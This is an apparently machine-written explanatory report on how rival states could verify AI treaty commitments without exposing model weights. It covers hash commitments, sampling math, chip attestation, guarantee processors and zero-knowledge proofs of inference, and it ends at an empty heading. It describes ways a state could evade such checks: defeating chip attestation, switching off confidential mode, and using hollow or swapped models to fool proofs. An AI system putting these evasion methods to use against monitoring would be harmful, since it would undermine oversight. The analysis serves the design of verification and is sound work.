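# Which AI safety commitments rival states could verify without exposing model weights

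## What would rivals need to check, and what must stay secret?

Verification in arms control means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. States exchange declarations, watch each other by satellite and send inspectors. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states would not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had worked out how to verify it, which took decades. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because effective inspection would have exposed the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology firms.

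Rival states, especially the United States and China, could agree to report how much computing power they hold, limit the training of new AI models, share the results of safety tests, keep certain models out of use, or give notice of serious incidents. Each side would want evidence that the other was complying, but the best evidence would often be the model itself, which neither side would hand over.

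Researchers in this field borrow terms from computer security, calling the state whose compliance is in question the prover and the state or body that checks compliance the verifier. In a two-sided agreement, each state is both.

### Weights, training, inference and compute

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. During training, a program runs large amounts of text or other data through the model and adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a question, write software or do other work. Training and inference both take computing power (compute), which people count in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

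AI development has three inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Harack and colleagues consider compute much the easiest to govern. Data and algorithms are files that are easy to copy, while chips must be manufactured, housed and powered. Few firms can make the best chips. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

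Model weights are very expensive to produce but easy to copy. Unlike an inspector who counts missiles, an inspector who copies the weights leaves with the model itself. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes two consequences of such a loss: the thief could erase what may be years of technological advantage, and could remove the safeguards, many of which are in the weights, and pass on an unrestricted version. Developers already have trouble keeping weights safe. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a study it wrote with the research organisation RAND, reports 38 distinct routes of attack and considers attackers up to well-funded state operations. A government that fears such theft will not agree by treaty to give its chief rival access to the weights.

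### The other secrets

Algorithms are the most valuable secret after weights, because a rival that learns how a model was built can build its own more cheaply. Training data may contain trade secrets or personal information. User data, meaning what people type into a model and what they get back, may include the business of companies, ministries and armies. A full log of work in a data centre would also reveal what the state is building, how fast, and for whom.

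Opinions differ on whether states need to keep their total computing capacity and the location of their sites secret. Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper, that a list of who owns which computing clusters is less sensitive than a record of what ran on them, because the record contains weights and algorithms that a competitor could exploit directly. The ownership list might help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. Harack and colleagues are more cautious, arguing that armed forces that consider chips crucial to their strength will not want a rival to know where all the chips are. A state that has been bluffing about its power has another reason to keep its total capacity secret.

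How much a state reveals by disclosing a computing site depends largely on what its rival can already see. Satellites show the rough scale of a large data centre, so confirming that a commercial site exists gives away little. Disclosing a military cluster that no satellite has identified would reveal more, and any agreement that covers every chip in a country will face this problem.

The verifier also needs to keep some of its tests secret. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) points out that a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge. A prover who knows the questions in advance can also prepare a model to pass them without making it any safer.

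### Four checks

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four parts. First, each state declares which large computing clusters it owns and what it uses them for, with that information protected. The verifier then checks whether the declarations are true, whether the declared activities are allowed, and whether anything is missing.

Suppose two states agree that neither will widely deploy a large new model until it has passed a test of whether it gives dangerous help with biological weapons. A state could cheat in four ways, and each calls for a different check.

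1. It trains a dangerous model, but submits a harmless one and declares that the harmless one came out of the training run. The verifier must check that declared work was done as claimed.
2. It declares the dangerous model honestly and deploys it without a pass, hoping that nobody notices. The verifier must check that declared models have the required properties.
3. It declares one safe model, and trains a second, secret one on the same chips. The verifier must check that known data centres run nothing undeclared.
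4. It does everything properly at its known sites and trains the secret model somewhere else. The verifier must check that no hidden data centres exist.

If all four checks succeed, every large use of compute is both declared and allowed, so no large violation is possible. If one check is missing, a sensible state that wants to cheat will choose a violation that only that check would have caught. A weak check creates a similar problem. If three checks would each catch a violation 95% of the time and the fourth only 10% of the time, the state will choose the kind of violation the fourth is meant to catch, and its chance of being caught will be about 10%. Baker and colleagues add that a state might commit several small violations, each below the threshold of one check, that add up to a large one. They suggest setting lower thresholds for the separate checks to allow for this.

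In their scheme, "large" means using thousands of advanced chips for several months. The scheme excludes smaller projects and may therefore miss some dangerous ones, since a model may not need mass deployment to do harm. Narrower promises need fewer checks. If a state only wants to prove how it trained a particular model, rivals don't need to search for hidden sites.

The checks also depend on each other. For example, a verifier might measure a data centre's electricity use and check whether the declared work accounts for it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), which analyses this method, has to assume that the declared work really ran, because a power meter cannot confirm it. Without that assumption, a prover could explain any amount of electricity use by declaring work that never ran.

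*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which deals with agreements that rely largely on control of hardware, divides the problem differently, into preventing escape from the control regime, preventing uncontrolled acquisition of resources, and detecting hidden capacity. The division by Baker and colleagues has the advantage of showing which secrets each check endangers. To find out what ran on a chip, the verifier has to get close to weights, algorithms and data. A search for hidden sites could instead reveal how much capacity a state has and where it is.

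A state can prove more easily that something exists than that it doesn't. It can prove existence by producing the thing, but to prove that it has no secret training run or secret building, it must rule out every place where one could be. This is more manageable for known data centres, because their chips can do only a limited amount of work, so the more of that capacity the state accounts for, the less is left for anything secret. Undeclared data centres can't be checked this way because their total capacity is unknown.

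### Fixing a record without showing it

A hash commitment can help a verifier check a declaration that it isn't allowed to read. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. Anyone with the data can quickly recompute the string, but it is infeasible to recover the data from the string or to find two different pieces of data that produce the same string. A state can therefore hand over the hash today and the data later, or never. If it does hand over the data, the verifier hashes it again, and the result won't match the original hash if even a single digit has been changed.

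*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes a way for North Korea to commit to a complete list of its weapons sites during nuclear disarmament but reveal the entries gradually. The United States wanted the full list at the outset, which North Korea had reason to see as a list of targets. Under the proposal, North Korea would divide its map into 151,200 grid points, write an entry for each (usually "nothing here"), and hash the entries. It would then hash the hashes together in pairs until a single string remained, which would commit it to the whole list. To open one entry later, it would supply the entry and 18 other hashes, which is enough to recompute the final string and reveals nothing about any other place.

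Each entry includes a random number, because otherwise the verifier could guess likely entries, hash each one and look for a match. If neither side trusts the other's choice of hash function, each can propose one, and they can combine the two so that the result is secure as long as either function is.

For AI, the entries would be records of computation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the prover keeps the data. When the verifier picks a hash, the prover must feed the matching data into a separate computing facility that both sides have secured. Machines there examine the data, and only an agreed result leaves the facility.

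A hash proves that a record has not changed since a state committed to it. The state could have committed to a false record, so someone still has to check that the entries are accurate.

### How many records to examine

Comparing every entry would take too much work and expose too much information, so the verifier checks a random sample. The prover must commit to the entries before learning which ones the verifier will open; otherwise it could make only those accurate.

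*Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) gives an example with missile silos. A state has 300 silos and pledges to keep missiles in no more than 100. It publishes a hashed list of 200 empty silos. Every six months, a public source of random numbers, such as a lottery or a University of Chile service that uses earthquake signals, picks an entry. The state opens that silo to view one day later, which is too soon to remove a missile. If the state has secretly loaded 150 silos, only 150 are empty, so at least 50 of the 200 entries must be false. If those entries name loaded silos, each draw has a 25% chance of hitting one, and ten draws over five years have a 94% chance. After ten years, an honest state would have revealed 20 empty silos and nothing about the rest.

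The general formula is short. If a fraction p of the records is false, one random check misses the falsehood with probability 1 − p. All of k independent checks miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a prover who misreports 0.1% of its records. With 3,200 checks, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − 0.999^3,200, or about 96%. That chance falls if the prover misreports a smaller share of its records, but it is about the same for a billion records as for a million.

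| Share of records that are false | Chance that 3,200 checks catch one | Checks needed for a 96% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | 320 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 3,200 |
| 0.01% | 27% | 32,000 |
| 0.001% | 3% | 320,000 |

In a cluster of 100,000 chips, 100 chips can do 0.1% of the work, so sampling at this rate would make large-scale cheating on the records very risky. But the formula assumes that every check of a false record detects it. If only half of these checks do, the 96% falls to 80%. Sampling also cannot find work that was never recorded, so finding hidden data centres requires other methods.

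Verification can deter cheating even if it might miss some violations. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* that a state that wants to cheat while staying in an agreement has to avoid detection every time, since the verifier needs to catch it only once. Such a state will hold back if the probability of being caught, multiplied by the damage it would suffer if caught, exceeds what it expects to gain.

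### Five questions for each commitment

For a promise to work between rivals, it must first specify something a verifier can check. A verifier couldn't measure whether a state is keeping a promise to "develop AI safely", but it could measure the number of operations in a training run or a score on an agreed test. Even a measurable rule may miss the danger that led the states to write it.

The next question is how the verifier would check a commitment and detect cheating. A hash mismatch may result from fraud or from a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. Cankaya warns in a draft that an agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, and that deterrence suffers if a cheater can always blame a fault.

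The prover will ask what the verifier could learn beyond whether the promise was kept. Even a facility that releases only "pass" or "fail" can leak a little information, because a device inside it could be rigged to fail as a signal, sending out one bit at a time.

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after some years of serious effort. Experts disagree widely about parts of that work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates for verification features built into AI hardware that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

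## Can an AI chip's own report of its work be trusted by a rival?

An AI chip handles all the code and data for its work, so it could produce a more complete record of that work than any outside instrument. A verifier with a power meter or a device on a network cable has to infer what the chip was doing, which leaves a cheating state some room to hide violations. Baker and colleagues conclude that security features built into chips offer more transparency than any other method they examined, but they also think these features have the worst hardware security problems. The verifier has to rely on a chip that its rival owns and that a company it distrusts may have made.

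The basic technique is hardware attestation. The chip produces a statement of what it has loaded and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the statement came from that chip and that nobody has altered it.

Cloud customers already use attestation. A firm that rents computers may not want the cloud company's staff to see its data, so it runs its work in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs inside. Chipmakers sell this as confidential computing. Attestation lets the customer confirm that the TEE is in place before sending any secrets.

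### How the chip produces its report

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, introduced confidential computing on its AI chips with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The company has published few details of the design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from patents, the open parts of Nvidia's code and experiments on an H100.

1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a secret identity key into the chip. Every chip has a different key, nobody can change it afterwards, and only a security processor inside the chip can read it. Nvidia also issues a certificate that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
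2. When the chip starts, code in its permanent memory checks that the next piece of firmware (low-level control software) carries Nvidia's signature. Only then does that firmware run, and it checks the piece after it. This is secure boot.
3. The chip measures its firmware by hashing it, and mixes the result with its secret to make a second key, the attestation key. Altered firmware would produce a different key.
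4. On request, the chip fills a report with 64 records, each containing the hash of a piece of firmware or a setting, and signs it with the attestation key.
5. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's own and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of them. It then downloads Nvidia's list of correct hashes and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

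None of these hashes covers the AI model. The model reaches the AI chip through an ordinary processor (CPU), which has its own TEE and signs a separate report containing a hash of the software it loaded at launch. To include the weights in the record, that software has to hash them and report the result. A verifier that has already examined the software and recognises its hash in the CPU's report then has reason to trust the reported hash of the weights.

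Baker and colleagues call the end product a workload certificate. It could state that a particular model was produced from particular code and data, or that a particular model gave a particular answer. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) names the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab as working on records of this kind for training.

### What the report leaves out

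Certificates prove that a chip did certain work, but they cannot show that it did nothing else unless the chip is unable to work without issuing them. Baker and colleagues think that secure boot that can never be switched off might achieve this. At present, confidential mode is optional, so a state could turn it on for permitted work and off for the rest. A state could also disguise weights or training data so that the certifying software failed to recognise them, a problem Baker and colleagues list as unsolved.

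Large training runs need thousands of chips working together, and current attestation covers much smaller groups. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested Nvidia's newer B300, which can seal groups of up to eight chips. They found that the attestation reports don't yet cover the software that routes data between the chips, which the machine's operator still controls. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, say that links between separate servers are even harder to protect.

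The report also contains no count of operations, which a limit on training would require. The H100 has internal counters for arithmetic operations. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers adapting them the cheapest way to build a meter, but also the weakest against a determined cheat, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging and firmware can access them. Nvidia's usual tools for profiling a chip's activity are disabled in confidential mode, since they could leak what the mode protects.

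Speed is less of an obstacle than it was. The two performance studies give these figures for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to Hopper:

| Work | Chip | Speed lost in confidential mode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, well configured | B200 | 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, standard software | B200 | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training on eight chips | B200 | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
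| Inference, before adjustments | B300 | 13–27% | Yin and Wang |

The arithmetic hardly slows down. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI, at 99.8% of normal speed. The delays come from moving data between the CPU and the AI chip, because the system encrypts each transfer and the transfers queue. Changing one software setting recovered 57% of the loss in their main test, and a larger change recovered up to 92% when the system was serving many users. Training slows down more because the chips constantly exchange encrypted data with one another. If the eight-chip figure held for a whole cluster, a 90-day training run would take about ten days to two weeks longer.

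Both studies come from companies in the confidential computing business, and Yin and Wang ran most of their measurements only once. Neither study tested whether the protection works.

### A second processor to check the rules

Confidential computing was a commercial product before anyone thought of using it for treaties. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a system designed with treaties in mind, called FlexHEG. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned the work. FlexHEG would put each AI chip, or a small group of them, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a simpler chip called a guarantee processor.

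All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which would check them against agreed rules and sign the result. Suppose two states agree to cap the number of operations used to train any model. Each guarantee processor would count the operations on its chip and send the encrypted count to the others working on the same training run. Together they would sign a statement that the total was within the limit. The verifier would not learn the total or anything about how the state trained the model.

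A guarantee processor could also enforce the rules by blocking forbidden work on the chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it might disable the chip without a firmware update every three months or so, and that updates might need the signatures of several states. This would make it hard for even a powerful state to leave an agreement, but it would also give foreign governments a say in whether that state's chips keep running. States that would not accept this could use the same hardware only for reporting.

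Reporting and enforcement need different enclosures. Petrie and Aarne argue that an enclosure used for reporting only needs to show visible traces of tampering, because a state that wants to stay in the agreement will avoid being caught. Enforcement has to work even against a state that no longer cares about being caught, so the enclosure must detect an intrusion and disable the chip before the intruder can bypass the rules.

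A separate guarantee processor has a practical advantage over features inside the AI chip, because its designers could put security first and publish the whole design. Chipmakers compete on speed and, Baker and colleagues report, often give up security for it. Petrie and Aarne favour a version that sits directly on the AI chip's data path, so the verifier need not trust the chip's inner workings. They suggest building the processor into the network card, which an outside firm might be able to do without the chipmaker's help.

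The main drawback is time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to build FlexHEG into all the leading chip designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Adding the parts to existing chips would be quicker. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought one such version could be ready in under two years. In April 2026, however, Ansari still classed such processors as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. He also noted that nobody had published an estimate of how much passing all of a chip's data through a second processor would slow the chip.

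Even a perfect guarantee processor could assess only the computation, not its purpose. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for security holes. The computation looks the same whether the owner means to repair the holes or exploit them.

### When the inspected state holds the chip

Confidential computing protects a customer against the operator of the machine, but in an arms control agreement the inspected state is both customer and operator. It owns the model, the chips and the building, and can work on the hardware unobserved for months. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's protections do not cover the most invasive physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the wiring. These attacks are difficult and likely to ruin the chip, but a state with hundreds of thousands of chips can lose some while it learns how to carry them out.

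In 2025 researchers with physical access to servers defeated the latest confidential computing protections of Intel, AMD and Nvidia, including the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) and SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop attackers with physical access. A customer who trusts the cloud company's physical security may accept that limit, but a treaty verifier suspects the people who control access to the machines.

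An operator could exploit some weaknesses without tools. Gu and colleagues found that some of the control information passing between the CPU and the AI chip is not encrypted, and that an operator could interfere with it and might partly undermine the integrity of the work. They could not assess the route that most AI software uses, because Nvidia keeps the code closed. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

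The wider record is mixed. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, despite its high security certificate. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. But phones have become much harder to break into since the early 2010s. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with a firmware update, while flaws in the silicon usually stay for the life of the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

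A state that extracted a chip's secret key could sign reports of work that the chip never did. But each chip has its own key, so faking the record of a large cluster would mean breaking into many chips, and inspectors could look for the damage. If a state had opened 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a cluster, inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them, by the sampling formula given earlier.

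Ansari argues that treaty hardware should make tampering evident, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals do at nuclear sites, rather than try to make it impossible. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state, and say that physical inspection can often make up for weak technology. But inspecting a sample of chips will not reveal an attack that leaves no trace or that works remotely on every chip of the same model.

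### When the other side made the chip

Chinese inspectors checking an American data centre full of Nvidia chips would rely on certificates, a revocation server and a list of correct hashes that all come from Nvidia, a company under American law. If the United States government obtained Nvidia's signing keys, it could approve firmware that produces false reports or vouch for chips that do not exist, and the inspectors would still see a valid report.

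If American inspectors check a Chinese data centre that uses the same chips, China has to worry about the supplier, because a hidden function in the chip might send secrets abroad or shut the chip down on command. Chinese-designed chips, such as Huawei's, would reverse both problems.

China has already raised this suspicion officially. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied the charge in a blog post the following month, writing that the company's chips contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and that building them in would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit.

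The regulator published no technical evidence, and Nvidia could not easily prove that its closed design had no hidden function. A chip used to verify a treaty might have much the same features that China objects to. It would report on its owner's activity to a foreign government, and in the enforcing version of FlexHEG it could stop working if foreign governments withheld approval.

Rivals would therefore want to examine the chips themselves for planted faults. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed techniques for this, from design to manufacture, and found that no single one gives sufficient protection. A saboteur could plant a fault in a design block bought from another firm, in the silicon, or when the factory packages the chip. Cankaya and colleagues point out that nobody can patch such faults once the chip is in use. Ilhan and colleagues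 recommend that neutral bodies carry out several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips where sabotage would do most harm.

For FlexHEG, Petrie and colleagues propose that states share the design documents and source code, monitor the factories, and take apart some finished devices to check whether they match the design. Baker and colleagues list the last step, matching a scan of a chip to its published design, as an unsolved research problem. This matching should be easier for a small guarantee processor than for an H100, which has 80 billion transistors.

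Cankaya and colleagues prefer to avoid relying on a chip's own report. Their device for fingerprinting a data centre's traffic contains no processor that both sides have to trust. Passive optical splitters send each side a copy of the light in the cable, so each can check what the other's equipment is doing without being able to interfere. However, the verifier still has to find out what the chips computed.

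### What the verifier would learn

An honest attestation reveals little. An Nvidia report identifies the individual chip and its firmware, so a verifier that collected reports from every chip could count the chips. A hash of the weights would also let the verifier recognise the same model if its hash appeared at another site, or confirm that a stolen copy of the model was genuine. FlexHEG could reveal less, because its processors would release only the answer to an agreed question.

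The damage from a breach of a chip's security depends on who is responsible. A state that breaks into its own chips can send its rival false reports about their work without exposing its own secrets. A rival that had planted a fault in those chips might be able to read everything on them, including the weights.

The risk is also high when one state's secrets are on another state's hardware. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the leading AI power could reassure its rivals by letting them run its best model on FlexHEG chips in their own countries, where they could use it but not copy it. Anyone who defeated the chips' enclosure could take the weights. A verifier that ran secret safety tests inside the other state's TEE would face a similar risk of having the tests stolen.

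### A test against real attackers

Most of these judgements rest on analysis or on attacks against commercial products. Lucid Computing, a start-up that develops verification tools, has set out to test a complete system. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute. Lucid is fitting its equipment to two servers with eight H100s each, while the servers continue to do the institute's normal work.

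The system has to support claims about where the chips are, how the institute is using them and which model they have loaded. Attestation by the chips' trusted execution environment (TEE) provides evidence of which model is loaded. To support the claim about use, the operator submits a signed description of each job, and a separate machine in the cluster checks it against measurements of power and network traffic. The power measurements should give the amount of computing to within 10%. An attacker who defeats the attestation still has to make the other measurements match the false claim.

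The institute's team will try to break the system. The team decides what to attack without showing Lucid the plan, and the institute and Lucid have agreed to publish the results even if they are bad. Amodo, a hardware firm in the same field, says in its 2026 post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that the testbed is already operating. Neither Lucid nor Amodo has reported any results from the attacks.

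Lucid describes the system as "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Sixteen chips are far fewer than a frontier developer uses, and the company says nobody has worked out how to extend the method to 100,000. It expects the hardest part to be installing so many monitoring devices and making sure each one is properly in place.

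## Can cryptography prove a claim about a model without revealing it?

A verifier that relies on attestation has to trust a chip that its rival owns. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. It is a file that lets anyone check that a statement is true without learning anything else. The prover can make the file on any chips, and the verifier checks it on its own computer with its own software. A forger would have to break the underlying cryptography.

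*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets out four properties that such a proof needs. An honest prover can always produce a proof that passes (completeness), while a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted (soundness). The checker learns nothing about the secret except that the statement is true (zero knowledge), and checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the computation (succinctness).

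### A proof for one layer

Each neuron in a neural network multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. For example, a layer might have two inputs and two neurons, with a function that turns negative sums into zero. The inputs are public (3 and 4), and the weights are secret (2 and −1 for the first neuron, −3 and 1 for the second).

- First neuron: 2 × 3 + (−1) × 4 = 2, so the output is 2.
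- Second neuron: (−3) × 3 + 1 × 4 = −5, so the output is 0.

The prover wants to show that its secret weights turn (3, 4) into (2, 0).

1. The prover commits to the four weights before it sees the inputs. It uses a relative of the hash commitment that also allows proofs about calculations on the hidden numbers.
2. Both sides write the layer as equations. Call the weights a, b, c and d, and the two sums s and t. Then 3a + 4b − s = 0 and 3c + 4d − t = 0. A public table lists every possible sum next to its output, and the pairs (s, 2) and (t, 0) must both appear in it.
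3. The prover commits to s and t. The verifier picks a random number r, and the prover shows that (3a + 4b − s) + r(3c + 4d − t) = 0. If either equation is false, at most one value of r makes the total zero. The prover also mixes random numbers into its messages to mask the weights.
4. The verifier checks the messages against the commitments and the table, and accepts or rejects.

Real systems combine billions of equations in this way. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that running 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words) through a model with 32 billion parameters, or weights, produces about 600 billion values to commit to. The system picks numbers like r from about 2^124 possibilities, so a cheating prover is very unlikely to pass by luck. It derives these numbers from a hash of everything the prover has sent so far, so the verifier need not be present and anyone can check the file later.

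The arithmetic in these systems wraps around like a clock. On a clock with seven hours, −5 and 2 are the same number, so a cheat could pass off the second neuron's −5 as 2. Solberg's arithmetic wraps around after about 2.1 billion values, but sums inside a large model can reach about a billion, so the proof must also show that every number stays in range.

AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. A proof needs an exact calculation, so Solberg converts the model to whole numbers and proves that version's calculations. A state would have to use the converted model for its real work too, or its proofs would describe a model it doesn't run. The conversion reduces the model's quality somewhat. The converted 32-billion-parameter model's first choice of next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time, although two newer models scored within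 two points of their originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

### What a valid proof establishes

A proof of inference shows that the prover has weights matching the cryptographic commitment and that those weights produce a given output from a given input, but not that anyone uses the model for real work.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such proofs mainly as protection for customers, who cannot otherwise tell whether a service has swapped in a different model. It also mentions a possible use in verifying limits on the pace of AI development. A customer can demand a proof with each answer, but a treaty verifier never sees the answers that a rival's ministries and laboratories receive. The rival could commit to a harmless model, prove thousands of its answers and do its real work with another. The verifier could rule this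 out only by matching the proofs to an independent record of what left the data centre, such as the hashed traffic log that Cankaya and colleagues propose.

A proof also doesn't show that a model is safe. Liang and colleagues warn against treating their certificates as proof of safety, because each covers only a stated score on chosen questions. A proof doesn't show that the chips did nothing else, either. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* notes that proofs of training depend on the operator's cooperation, so a state can leave out its secret runs.

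The same paper cites a finding by Gong and colleagues (2026) that a "hollow" model can pass a zero-knowledge proof of inference with little computation. The toy layer shows how this is possible in principle. If all four weights are zero, the output is zero for every input. The equations hold and the proof is valid, but the prover knew the answer without doing any arithmetic. A large model could likewise have the declared number of layers and weights but do very little real computation.

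A state could mislead a verifier that uses proofs to account for a data centre's time. It could declare that its chips are busy running a 400-billion-parameter model, prove the outputs of a hollow model that takes less time to run, and use the time saved to train another model in secret.

The verifier needs evidence that the committed model is worth running, which the protocol of Liang and colleagues could provide. The state commits to a model, the verifier then chooses test questions, and the state proves the committed model's score on them. A useless model would fail a hard test, and the state can't replace it after seeing the questions. The proofs of everyday work must refer to the same commitment, or the state could pass the test with a good model and fill its records with a useless one. A small, capable model padded to look large might still pass. To prevent this, the pass mark would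 have to be higher than any much smaller model could reach, and it will have to keep rising as small models improve.

### The cost of proving an answer

The overhead of proving inference has fallen substantially. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put the usual overhead at a thousand times the original computation or more. They timed zkLLM, a system from 2024, at 388 seconds for a single inference by a 7-billion-parameter model. Two systems published in late 2026 have much lower overheads. Solberg's Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference itself. Anthropic's FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as long, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

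Each time in this table is for a single AI chip, though the chips differ:

| System | Parameters | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 s for one inference | 183 kB | Yes | Anchuri and colleagues |
| zkLLMPoT | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 s for 512 tokens | 17–20 MiB | Yes | Liang and colleagues |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 s for 512 tokens | Not given | Yes | Liang and colleagues |
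| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No | Solberg |
| FlashProve | 401 billion | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes | Solberg |

The zkLLMPoT times are estimates, which Liang and colleagues got by timing the separate operations on made-up data and adding up the times. FlashProve's model is a mixture of experts, which uses only about 16 billion of its 401 billion parameters for any one token.

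Sable proves a complete reply, including the random choices a model makes between likely tokens, for 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request at public prices. But it isn't zero-knowledge, because each proof reveals some values calculated from the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights themselves. One chip could produce that many in about three weeks. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

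FlashProve hides the weights, as rivals would insist, but it proves less about each reply. According to Solberg, a proof by default checks only whether one token was the model's first choice after a passage of 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random choices between tokens, and it accepts replies that have been cut short. One commitment to the weights can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs.

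The software that makes and checks proofs could also be faulty. Anthropic's team used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound and hides the weights, but has only tested the programs that run it. A bug in the checking program could let a false proof through. Each state could reduce that risk by writing its own checker.

Another way to reduce the computation needed for a proof is to prove only part of the model's calculation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the prover commits to the calculation and then proves a sample of the model's layers. The paper reports tests on models from GPT-2 up to Llama-2-70B, with a single run on the largest. The main tests used no outside source of randomness to choose the sample. Rivals would need one, because a prover that can influence the choice could keep redoing its commitment until the sample missed the false layers.

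A state would want to generate its proofs on AI chips. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured only 57 tokens a minute on an ordinary processor, for a model with 0.27 billion parameters. FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second on one H100, an AI chip.

### A faster check with a weaker guarantee

Anchuri and colleagues propose a much faster method that checks a few random paths through the network. The prover runs the model, records the output of every neuron and commits to the record. The verifier picks an output neuron at random. The prover then opens that neuron's value, its weights and the values that fed into it, and the verifier recomputes the neuron's value from them. The verifier repeats this with one of the neurons that fed the first, and continues back to the input.

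For Llama-2-7B, committing to the record took 5.8 milliseconds. On the same machine, zkLLM took about 67,000 times as long to make its proof. The verifier needed 12 milliseconds to check a path, compared with 2.36 seconds for a zkLLM proof. The path proof was larger, at 3.4 MB to zkLLM's 183 kB.

The path check is fast because it gives up full soundness. A zero-knowledge proof covers every step and holds against any feasible way of cheating. The path check relies on what Anchuri and colleagues call trace separation, meaning that if two models give clearly different answers, their internal values also differ in many places, so a random path is likely to run into a difference. Their experiments support this for a cheat who substitutes another model. Llama-2-7B and its chat version differed measurably along the sampled paths. The team also tried to forge records for the chat version, and no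 forgery came close to passing in about 3.5 million path checks.

A cheat who isn't limited to running another model could avoid detection more easily by altering a single neuron. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, the width of Llama-2-7B's main layers, a random path would have at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of including the altered neuron. By the earlier sampling formula, a 95% chance of detection would require checking about 12,300 paths.

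Each path also shows the verifier some of the real weights. Anchuri and colleagues discuss adding zero knowledge and expect the check would still be much faster than existing proofs, but they have not built that version. Until someone does, rivals could use the path check on secret models only where the revealed values cannot leave, such as a facility that both sides have secured.

### The cost of proving a training run

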